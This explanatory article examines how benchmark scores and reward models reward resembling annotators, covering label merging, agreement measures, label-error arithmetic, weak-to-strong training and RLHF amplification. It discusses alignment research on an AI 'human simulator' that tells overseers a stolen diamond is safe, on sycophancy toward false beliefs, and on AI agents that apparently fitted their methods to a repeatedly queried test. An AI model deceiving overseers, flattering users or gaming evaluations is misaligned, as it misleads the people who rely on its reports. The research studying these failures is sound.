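# How far evaluation scores reward resembling the people who wrote the reference labels

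## How human judgements become reference labels, scores and rewards

To evaluate most AI systems, developers collect questions or tasks, attach a person's answer, rating, text or preference to each one, and count how often the system's output matches it. The item the person supplies is the *reference label* (many papers write "gold label"). The people who supply labels are *annotators*, and those hired for one dataset form its *annotator pool*. A score that counts matches, or measures how close the outputs come to the labels, is an *agreement score*. Developers also use human judgements in training. They fit a second model to people's preferences, then adjust the system until the second model scores it highly.

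An agreement score goes up when a system is *correct*, meaning its answer is true or meets a standard that anyone can check without asking the annotators. It also goes up when the system shares the annotators' mistakes, tastes and writing habits. How much each contributes to the score depends partly on decisions developers make long before any system is tested.

### One item, from question to score

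*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark for testing software that looks for unsupported statements in the output of language models. One item pairs a short passage about the Battle of Gettysburg with the question of when the battle took place. A language model's three-sentence answer gave the dates as 1 to 3 July 1863, placed the battle near Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, with over 50,000 casualties, and called it the turning point of the Civil War.

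To label such answers, the developers trained a pool of 18 annotators fluent in English and audited their work. The instructions asked for a label on every sentence: supported by the passage, contradicted by it, not mentioned in it, or supplementary (a remark that does not bear on the question). In the first round, two annotators labelled each item. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The developers then removed several low performers and collected three labels for each remaining item. In both rounds they kept the most frequent label. The Gettysburg sentences were labelled supported, not mentioned and supported, the second because the passage gives no casualty figure. A whole answer takes the strictest label that any of its sentences received, so the reference label for this answer is "unfaithful".

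The usual estimate of casualties at Gettysburg is about 51,000, so the sentence marked as unsupported is historically sound. Annotators were also told to mark a plainly false statement as supported if the passage supports it. Because of these instructions, the label records fidelity to the passage. A detector gains a point if it flags the Gettysburg answer and loses one if it accepts the answer because the casualty figure is accurate.

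The way several judgements are merged into one label deserves as much attention as the instructions. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes how majority vote turns the annotations into a "hard" label, which is 0 or 1 in a yes-or-no task. A three-to-two vote therefore produces the same label as a unanimous one. The alternative is *adjudication*, a second, more careful decision on the right label. For *TenetBench*, a Russian corpus that tests whether AI assistants help professionals breach their own codes of ethics, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) had three specialists and an adjudicator examine 660 answers to 141 harmless requests. The share of answers judged to break the code was 13.6 per cent by the adjudicator's label, 18.9 per cent by majority vote with the adjudicator only breaking ties, and 21.3 per cent when every annotation was counted separately, so the method of merging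 alone could raise the reported violation rate by more than half.

Some developers also drop items whose labels are hard to merge into one. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, keeps its adjudicated labels separate from the individual ones, so readers can still see who disagreed, but it leaves out four items because more than one label was defensible. Dropping such items is reasonable, but it gives a benchmark a larger share of questions on which its annotators happened to agree.

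### Three kinds of score

Once the labels are fixed, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the system's output matches the reference label. It suits multiple-choice questions and classifications such as the one above.

When the output is free text, developers have often measured its similarity to a reference text that a person wrote. BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004) count the words and short word sequences that the two texts share. Later metrics use a trained model to compare meaning. Word overlap is a crude guide to error. When building TRIVIA+, its developers looked for bad answers by selecting those of a large commercial model whose ROUGE similarity to the human-written answer was below 0.1. Annotators found only 18.4 per cent of that model's answers in the finished set unfaithful to their passages.

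The remaining kind of score is based on preference. A person or a *judge model* compares two responses to the same prompt, and a system's *win rate* is the share of comparisons that its responses win. A judge model is a language model that developers use to grade or compare other models' outputs. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on training from human feedback, reproduces a typical prompt for a judge model, with instructions to act as an impartial judge, explain its reasoning, and finish with a code for the first response, the second or a tie. A language model can also supply the reference labels, and is then called a *model annotator*. GPT-4 labelled the preference dataset UltraFeedback in this way.

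A preference score can also take the form of a *reward*, a number that a trained model assigns to a single response. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that evaluation metrics and reward models both take in generated text and return a score for its quality. Researchers in the two areas mostly ignore each other's work and, by Gehrmann's account, repeat each other's mistakes. The two can be considered together when asking whether a score rewards resemblance to the people who wrote the labels. The practical difference is that rewards are used to train the system being scored.

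### From preferences to a reward model

A *preference dataset* is a collection of judgements about which of two or more responses is better. Companies seldom publish how they gather theirs. In *Preference Data*, Lambert calls this one of the most opaque parts of the process and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent public releases.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the latest of these in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They took real users' prompts, generated responses with 17 language models, and had more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compare the responses in pairs. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The team kept the three closest judgements for each pair and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely.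 They then averaged the three judgements for each of the remaining pairs, of which there were about 40,000.

The usual way to turn such comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. With scores *a* and *b*:

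P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with another.

A *reward model* is a model that learns to produce these scores. Developers usually take a language model and add a layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. For each pair in the dataset the model scores the response that the annotators chose and the one they rejected, and the training procedure computes

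loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

and adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. If the chosen response leads by two points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and the adjustment is correspondingly strong. Wang and colleagues used a variant of this loss, but the principle is the same.

That formula has no term for whether a response is true. If annotators pick a fluent mistake over a clumsy correct answer, the model fits its data better when it scores the mistake higher. As Lambert notes, the chosen response is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The formula also gives each response a single score, so it can't represent different annotators wanting different things. If 60 out of 100 people prefer response A to response B, the best fit scores A higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.4. A system that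 only seeks the highest score will then produce A every time, even though 40 people preferred B.

Developers use the reward in several ways. In rejection sampling they generate many responses to each prompt, keep those with the highest scores and train the system on them. In reinforcement learning they adjust the system directly, so as to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

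where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the system's output probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. Wang and colleagues trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in this manner. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 user prompts on which a judge model compares responses, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model built from their English-language data, and to 69.8 with one built from their multilingual data. The two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their annotators, so the gap is no clean measure of whose taste mattered. Still, no answer key entered at either end. One set of preferences drove the training and another measured the gain.

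### What agreement between annotators measures

Before they release a dataset, careful developers check how well the annotators agree with one another. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is obvious when one label is very common, since two people who barely read the items would still coincide most of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

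κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance term is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. If both annotators call half the items acceptable, we would expect them to agree on half of all the items by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table below gives three invented cases in which two annotators each label 100 items "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and agree on 90.

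| Case | Both "acceptable" | Only the first "acceptable" | Only the second "acceptable" | Both "unacceptable" | Chance agreement | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels evenly split | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One label dominates | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| First annotator never varies | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

When annotators rate nearly everything acceptable, the agreement expected by chance rises to about the level of observed agreement, and kappa falls toward zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports this problem in ratings of legal texts, where small fluctuations can push kappa below zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which labels social media commentary on AI harms, reports a kappa of exactly 0.000 on subsets where one annotator always chose the dominant label, as in the last row.

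TenetBench asked specialists to rate, among other things, whether each generated request was plausible for the profession. One label accounts for 0.982 of all their ratings. Kappa is 0.000, yet even the least agreeing pair of annotators gave the same label on 0.949 of the items. Together, these figures show that nearly all the requests were plausible and that the ratings contain almost no information about which ones were not. Kappa alone could be misread as evidence that the specialists were guessing. Raw agreement alone could be misread as evidence of fine discrimination, although an annotator who called every request plausible without reading it would have done about as well.

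Many researchers now report Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing among agreement measures, describes AC1 as more stable when labels are unbalanced. For two labels, its chance term is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of one of them, and this term shrinks as that label comes to dominate. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) stresses that nobody observes "chance" separately from the data. Each coefficient derives it from an assumption about how annotators would label in the absence of real agreement, so AC1 measures something different from kappa and is not a corrected version of it. Agreement scores also depend on which judgements and items are filtered out. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, which they attribute partly to removing outlying judgements and the most disputed pairs.

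Whichever coefficient one picks, a high value shows that the annotators are alike. They may be alike because they all see the truth, or because they had the same training, read the same instructions or fell for the same trap. In TRIVIA+, individual annotators were right about 77 per cent of the time by the developers' measure. Where two agreed, accuracy rose to 89 per cent, which is a real gain and still leaves one agreed label in nine wrong. (How far a score can drift from correctness under such conditions is a matter of arithmetic, which the next section works through.)

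Agreement between a person and a model has the same ambiguity. The judge model in TenetBench had an AC1 of 0.915 with the adjudicated human label on whether an answer violated the code, higher than any pair of human annotators (0.731 to 0.840). Anichkov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that either side is right. The judge and the annotators had both received two notes describing how each request was designed to threaten the code. When the team removed the notes from the judge's prompt, AC1 fell to 0.872. The notes may have carried real information about the case, or they may have pushed them all in the same direction, and the study's design cannot separate these explanations.

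### True answers, tastes and mixtures

What it means for a score to be biased towards its annotators depends on the question they answered.

"When was the Battle of Gettysburg fought?" has a true answer, so a reference label that gave the wrong year would be an error, however many annotators voted for it. Bias towards the annotators here means credit for *shared error*, where a system earns the point by giving the same wrong year as the label and would lose it by giving the right one.

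In *Lecture 8*, Lambert sets two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. A label saying that the first is better can't be checked against a record, as a date can, but it can misrepresent the *target population*, the people whose judgement the score is meant to stand for. Bias towards the annotators then means that their taste has replaced that of the target population. The same applies to questions of value. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) argues that when a majority vote marks a disputed tweet as "not hate speech", the label erases the disagreement, and systems trained on it pick up the perspective of whoever adjudicated.

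Whether annotators report facts or represent a population changes which checks make sense. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of what annotators are for, Coyne (2026) argues that agreement between annotators is a fitting test when they report facts but not when they represent a population, because a varied population ought to disagree. By similar reasoning, majority vote is defensible for facts, but an estimate of community standards should keep the share of votes on each side. Coyne adds that the target is sometimes the developers' own view. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early system trained on human preferences, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants for the annotation work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. The declared aim was to resemble a particular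 group, so an unrepresentative pool of annotators was not a defect by that standard.

Most judgements of quality mix fact and taste. In another of Lambert's examples, an annotator compares two replies about the capital of France. One is "Paris", and the other adds when it became the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer reply, perhaps because the added facts are true and useful, which anyone could check, or perhaps because the annotator likes fuller answers. Length is a *style feature*, a property of wording or layout that can change while the content stays the same. Other examples are lists, dialect and a confident tone. If the added date were wrong, the annotator might well have preferred the longer reply anyway. Bias towards the annotators here means that a system can win by writing the way they like, and the win will be scored as quality. The record of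 the comparison shows which reply was chosen but not why, so Coyne would have annotators judge the separable parts of a response separately.

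## Why agreement with a label can part from being correct

Take a yes-or-no question that has a true answer, such as whether a passage supports a sentence. Let *a* be the share of a benchmark's reference labels that are correct, *u* the chance that a system matches a correct label, and *v* the chance that it matches a wrong one. The agreement score counts both kinds of match:

S = *au* + (1 − *a*)*v*

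True accuracy includes the same matches with correct labels. Where the label is wrong, however, the system is right only if it disagrees, and with two possible answers disagreeing is enough:

C = *au* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*)

Subtracting one from the other removes the term for correct labels:

S − C = (1 − *a*)(2*v* − 1)

The score equals true accuracy if the system repeats exactly half of the wrong labels, is too high if it repeats more, and is too low if it repeats fewer. The gap between the score and true accuracy can't exceed the share of labels that are wrong. The table below applies this to 1,000 items, of which 900 have correct labels.

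| System | Correct labels matched (of 900) | Wrong labels matched (of 100) | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 900 | 0 | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| 95% accurate, errors unrelated to the labels' errors | 855 | 5 | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| Imitator | 855 | 80 | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Perfect copy of the labels | 900 | 100 | 100.0% | 90.0% |

The imitator scores 3.5 points higher than the faultless system, even though it gets an eighth of the items wrong. It also scores higher than the 95 per cent system, which is right just as often on the correctly labelled items and much more often on the mislabelled ones.

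Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test, because they often have to compare it with another imperfect test. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with 1,000 cases, 100 errors in the reference and a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the two sets of errors are independent, the classifier appears to be right on 740 cases, or 74 per cent, which is the same six-point loss that the formula gives. Correlated errors raise the measured accuracy instead. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* compares a hypothetical test that detects 80 per cent of infections with a reference test that misses half of them. If the tests miss infections independently, the measured detection rate is still 80 per cent, but a correlation of 0.4 between their results in infected people raises it to 96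 per cent.

### When the less accurate system wins

Suppose system 1 is more accurate than system 2. System 2 still gets the higher score whenever

(1 − *a*)(*v*₂ − *v*₁) > *a* |*u*₁ − *u*₂|

In the table, the imitator matches 45 fewer correct labels than the faultless system but 80 more wrong ones, so the ranking reverses. If it had repeated only 40 wrong labels, it would have scored 89.5 per cent and stayed behind. Wrong labels cannot put a less accurate system ahead by more than twice their share of all labels.

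Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. For ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, their first estimate was 6 per cent, and a slower review by experts suggested closer to 20. An average error rate of 3.3 per cent leaves any lead under 6.6 points open to doubt in principle, and leading systems are often much closer together than that. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that the leading systems for choosing the right dictionary sense of a word in context score within a point of one another.

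Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet items whose labels they had corrected, to see whether the rankings reversed. On these items, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. The ranking on the whole benchmark barely changed, because the correctly labelled items outnumbered the mislabelled ones.

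I would not read too much into the size of that reversal.

On mislabelled items, every match with the original label is a mistake, so models that rank high on the original labels tend to rank low on the corrected ones. The way the errors were found may also have affected the rankings. A program used ResNet-50's predictions to flag suspicious labels and propose alternatives, and the corrected items were those where most crowdworkers accepted the alternative. ResNet-18 is similar to ResNet-50, so it may have done well partly because its predictions resemble the ones used to make the corrections.

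*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that, across nine judge models, scores rose with the similarity between judge and candidate, even after controlling for accuracy. In one comparison, models answered the same questions in free text, which a judge model marked without an answer key, and as multiple choice, which the researchers marked against the true answers. The judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71 per cent of the free-text answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, the Llama model scored higher, with 51 per cent against 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

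With more than two possible answers, disagreeing with a wrong label no longer guarantees being right. If *w* is the chance that the system gives the true answer where the label is wrong, the gap becomes

S − C = (1 − *a*)(*v* − *w*)

When an item has more than two options, a system can gain points by replacing its own wrong answer with the label's wrong answer, with no change in accuracy. Accidental matches with wrong labels are also rarer. A system that errs 5 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options matches 5 per cent of wrong labels on yes-or-no items, but only 1.7 per cent on items with four options. Frequent shared errors therefore point to a common cause, though that cause may be a tempting wrong option rather than imitation.

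Wrong labels can make a model's score too low or too high, and studies have measured both effects. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) re-marked 103 vision models on a benchmark of images that earlier models had failed. Under strict marking against corrected answers, 26 per cent of the best model's original errors were marked correct, and 13 per cent of its original successes were marked wrong because they named things absent from the picture. In the word-sense study, experts changed the labels of 211 items, and GPT-5.5's mark changed from wrong to right on 190 of them and from right to wrong on 5. However, models had proposed the items for review, so the experts were less likely to see mistakes that the models shared with the old labels.

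### Learning to predict the labeller

Developers often train a system on labels from the same source as the test labels, so the system can learn that source's habits. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports an experiment with the same artificial errors in the training and validation labels. The models appeared to perform well even when 25 per cent of the labels were wrong.

Copying annotators' errors raises a system's score only when the labels are wrong more often than right on some type of question that the system can recognise. If annotators make mistakes at random, the system can't predict when, so its best guess at the label is still the true answer. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the incentive to copy predictable errors, and it makes the pattern easier to learn.

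In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raise this as a concern about systems that have more information than their labellers. They imagine an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. To predict accurately, it has to represent what is really happening, including any tampering with the camera. Developers then train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers, using cases simple enough for them to be confident.

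Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" takes the answer from what the predictor has computed and puts it in human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. They agree on every case that people judge correctly. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

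Even perfect labels can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, so the outcome depends on which one the training method happens to find first. Mistaken labels give the human simulator the higher score, because it reproduces the mistakes. In the table above, the direct translator corresponds to the faultless system, which scores 90 per cent, and the human simulator corresponds to the perfect copy, which scores 100.

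Christiano and colleagues treat label errors as the more tractable half of the problem. Developers could penalise only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, train a second AI to point out where the human may have erred, or recheck the few examples that most influence the result. A method that needs only 10,000 examples could also tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. Their argument deliberately addresses the worst case, showing that training could produce a human simulator but not estimating how often it would. Two findings cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggest that the outcome could be better: language models can partly judge whether their own answers are correct, and researchers can recover truth-related information from the models' internal states. If a system already represents the truth, it may be easier to train it to report that than to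 model its labellers' mistakes in detail.

### How much students copy in experiments

Researchers have tested this by using a small model in place of the fallible human. The small model labels new examples, a larger "student" model trains on those labels, and the researchers score the student against the true labels. They report the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the student performs only as well as the small model and 1 if it performs as well as a student trained on true labels.

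*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) did this with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On language tasks they recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. But students also copied their supervisors' errors. Their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is impossible unless *v* is above zero. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once.

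Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them. An added training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers reduced the copying further. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. But greater size alone doesn't reliably reduce copying. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), students trained without such additions agreed with their supervisors on 87 to 90 per cent of items at every size tested.

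Results were much weaker when the task was to predict which chatbot response people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap. The "true" labels were human preferences, so the experiment measured how well a student could recover human judgement from a small model's version of it. It could not show what happens when the human judgement is mistaken.

Work since 2025 has mostly clarified when copying occurs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the student's expected gain depends on how much it differs from its teacher. Goel and colleagues found in experiments with 12 pairs of models that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as they improve, which would reduce this source of correction.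 Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a simplified image classifier in *From Linear to Nonlinear* and found that, with plentiful data, it corrects labels early in training but can deteriorate if training continues.

The kind of error matters as much as the amount. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for a class of simple learners, a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 under one and 6 under the other.

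In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic report that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the weak-to-strong performance gap. A team of AI agents reached 0.97 within five days. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they may have fitted their methods to the test. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on a production-scale model, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

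Models therefore copy some of the mistakes in their training labels, and how many they copy depends on the training method. It is less clear how far these results apply to human labellers. Large models seem to be poor at imitating a small model's mistakes, but they may imitate human mistakes more easily because they have been trained on so much text that contains them.

### When there is no true answer

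For questions of taste or value, *a* has no meaning, and what counts is the distance between the annotator pool and the target population. Suppose a share *q* of the pool prefers response A to response B, a share *p* of the target population does, and the system produces A a share *s* of the time. Then

agreement with pool − agreement with target population = (2*s* − 1)(*q* − *p*)

If 60 per cent of the labellers but only 45 per cent of the target population prefer the longer of two replies, a system that always writes the longer one scores 60, but would score 45 if the target population had written the labels. A system that always writes the shorter one scores 40, but would score 55. The ranking is reversed because most labellers prefer the longer reply and most of the target population prefer the shorter one. If 52 per cent of the target population preferred the longer reply, the ranking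 would be right, but the measured lead would be 20 points instead of 4.

The pool's own labels can't show how far the pool as a whole differs from the target population. *BA-DPO* (2026), which models each annotator's bias towards a feature of the responses, proves that preference labels determine those biases only up to a common offset. The labels can show that one annotator likes the feature more than another does, but not whether all the annotators like it more than the target population would. Li and Cai prove a similar result for facts, showing that disagreements between supervisors provide no information about an error they all share. In both cases, measuring the shared bias or error requires information from outside the pool.

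### How training enlarges a slight preference

A small distance can matter a great deal once developers train on the preferences. For the training objective described earlier, reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, the ideal result has a known form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

For any two responses, training multiplies the odds of one against the other by exp(difference in reward / β). Suppose annotators choose one wording over another 52 times in 100. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is then ln(52/48), or about 0.08. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the preferred wording by exp(0.8), or about 2.2. If the starting model used both wordings equally often, the trained model uses the preferred one 69 per cent of the time. With β = 0.05 the share is 83 per cent, and with β = 1 it is 52 per cent, the same as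 the annotators' rate.

The same calculation shows how much it matters when a pool exaggerates a taste that the target population shares. At β = 0.1, a 60-to-40 preference multiplies the odds by about 58.

These figures assume that the reward model recovers the annotators' log-odds exactly, that the two responses differ in nothing else that affects the reward, and that training reaches its ideal end point. They also depend on the scale of the rewards. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, so a β of 0.1 means little unless the reward scale is known. The preference must also be stable enough to learn. With a single pair of wordings, a two-point lean would need about 2,500 comparisons to be two standard errors from an even split, although a reward model can pool evidence about a style feature from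 many different pairs.

Collecting more labels tends to average out random differences between annotators, but not a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions. If a fifth of the labels come from such conditions, and each is 15 percentage points more likely to favour a certain kind of response, an even split becomes 53 to 47. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured this effect in real preference data.

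Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a trait more common only if the trait is correlated with high reward among the responses the starting model already gives. Annotators could favour a trait in most comparisons without making it more common, if they reject it very strongly in a few. The team tested this on agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Endorsement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Sampling more responses and keeping the one with the highest reward made endorsement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others.

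### When imitation is the aim

If a question asks what people prefer, a system that predicts what they would say (a human simulator) answers it and is the right thing to build. This reasoning holds when the annotators are the target population or a fair sample of it. It also holds when developers openly choose a particular group's judgement as their standard, as the InstructGPT researchers did with their own judgement.

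The case for treating annotators' preferences as correct fails when their choice rests on a factual mistake. People who prefer a longer reply about Paris, unaware that it gives a wrong date, presumably don't want the date to be wrong. The case is also weaker if haste or strain led annotators to a choice they would not otherwise have made. A fair sample of annotators justifies imitating the full spread of their answers. If 52 per cent of them prefer one kind of answer and a system gives it 69 per cent of the time, the system no longer resembles the people who supplied the labels.

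## What is on record about who made the labels

Measuring how far an annotator pool differs from the target population requires knowing who was in the pool. *Label provenance* is the record of who or what produced a label, how the developers recruited any human annotators, and what they told them. For most datasets this record has little detail, and for some it is wrong.

### Research papers

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, measured how much papers in natural language processing (NLP) disclose about their annotators. They searched titles and abstracts from the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". They found 1,603 papers describing 2,667 annotation tasks, each defined as one group of annotators applying one set of instructions to one set of data.

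A language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, read the papers and filled in a form with 26 categories for each task. To check its answers, twelve researchers filled in the same form for 72 tasks in 41 other papers, with at least two people on each, and then settled their disagreements. The model's answers matched the settled answers 79.9 per cent of the time and the individual answers given beforehand 74.8 per cent of the time. Two people working separately matched each other 79.2 per cent of the time.

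Accuracy varied widely around these averages. The model was correct about 97 per cent of the time on whether a paper gave the annotators' age or gender, but 59 per cent of the time on how the researchers recruited annotators and 53 per cent on the annotators' expertise. People also often got those two wrong (they were right 66 and 52 per cent of the time), largely because the papers are vague.

Subject to that caution, the audit found that papers named a source of annotators for 90.4 per cent of tasks and covered expertise for 86.5 per cent, but described training for only 18.7 per cent and language proficiency for 24.0 per cent. The expertise figure overstates how often papers reported expertise, because it includes the roughly 40 per cent of tasks that the model classed as needing no special knowledge. Papers stated a level of expertise for about 47 per cent of tasks. A named source can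 also be as vague as "crowdsourcing" or "students".

| Reported for a task | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of annotators | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

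Papers reported annotators' political orientation for 15 of the 2,667 tasks. This information matters a good deal when annotators judge hate speech or political stance, though hardly at all when they mark verbs. Papers on such politically sensitive subjects were no better documented overall than others, and fewer than 35 per cent of them reported whether the annotators were native speakers. Across all subjects, papers reported keeping the spread of annotators' votes as the final label for only 14 tasks.

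Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against assuming that a team skipped a practice because its paper doesn't report it. A team may have trained its annotators for a week and cut the sentence about it to save space. The omission prevents anyone outside the team from checking, but it isn't evidence that the labels are biased or that the annotator pool was poor. The true reporting rates are probably somewhat lower than the table suggests, since a paper that mentions annotation in its abstract is more likely to describe it properly.

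Researchers who build datasets document their annotators much better than do researchers who hire people to rate a model's outputs. Evaluation studies more often leave out recruitment, pay, training and quality control, and the gap persisted throughout the period. This matters because the ratings in an evaluation study often support its main claim, that people preferred the new system. The audit also raises the possibility that some of the unnamed raters are the papers' own authors, who have a stake in the result and share whatever taste shaped the system.

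In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist for authors that includes questions about their annotators. Reporting improved between the two halves of the table, but it was already improving before the checklist. Kunilovskaya and colleagues fitted a trend to 2018–2021 and extended it to compare with the later years. They found a modest step up in 2022 and slower progress afterwards. The growing number of evaluation studies doesn't explain the slowdown, because reporting in dataset papers levelled off at about the same time. The checklist may have formalised what careful authors were already starting to do. The comparison has only four years on either side, so it can't show much about cause.

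### Well-known benchmarks

A gap in the documentation of a famous benchmark, whose scores developers constantly quote, does more harm than one in an obscure paper. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined the public documentation of 16 resources (11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images). Two reviewers scored each resource on several criteria, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a mention and 2 for something a user could inspect, such as a data field. They agreed on 99 per cent of the scores.

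The 16 resources averaged 0.56 out of 2 for annotator visibility, which covers expertise, background, recruitment, pay and quality control. Nine mention their annotators, but none provides details about them that a user could inspect. MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, both scored 0. Their documentation says the questions come from examinations but does not identify the examiners who decided which answers were right, who are in effect the annotators. A zero means less for collections of captions gathered from the web, which have no annotators in the usual sense.

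All 16 resources received full marks for saying where their content came from, but none did more than mention the users or settings that its scores are meant to inform. The resources therefore lack information about the target population as well as the annotator pool.

The text of a benchmark gives some clues to its writers' habits, though spelling doesn't reveal who they were. In the 11 text benchmarks, American forms made up between 62.4 and 94.4 per cent of the spellings, dates, times and units that Nayeem and Rafiei could classify. A system can lose points for using a different form. Nayeem and Rafiei took 12 correct answers from DROP, a reading test, and changed only the regional spelling or the order of the date. The official exact-match scorer accepted four of them and rejected the rest, although they were still correct. Twelve answers are too few to estimate how often this happens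 in practice.

### Commercial preference data

Far less is public about the people whose preferences train commercial systems. OpenAI disclosed in 2022 that about 40 contractors had supplied the labels for InstructGPT and described how it screened them. NVIDIA has more recently described a much larger pool of annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference. Such disclosures are unusual. As of 2026, according to Lambert, nobody has released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI preferences used to train the latest models is also unknown.

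*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. Companies earn some of the points by naming their main sources of newly commissioned human data and publishing the instructions given to the workers. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The drop partly reflects a revised list of indicators, but the researchers also found companies withholding information they had previously published. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was one of the most opaque subjects. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) had listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers remained opaque.

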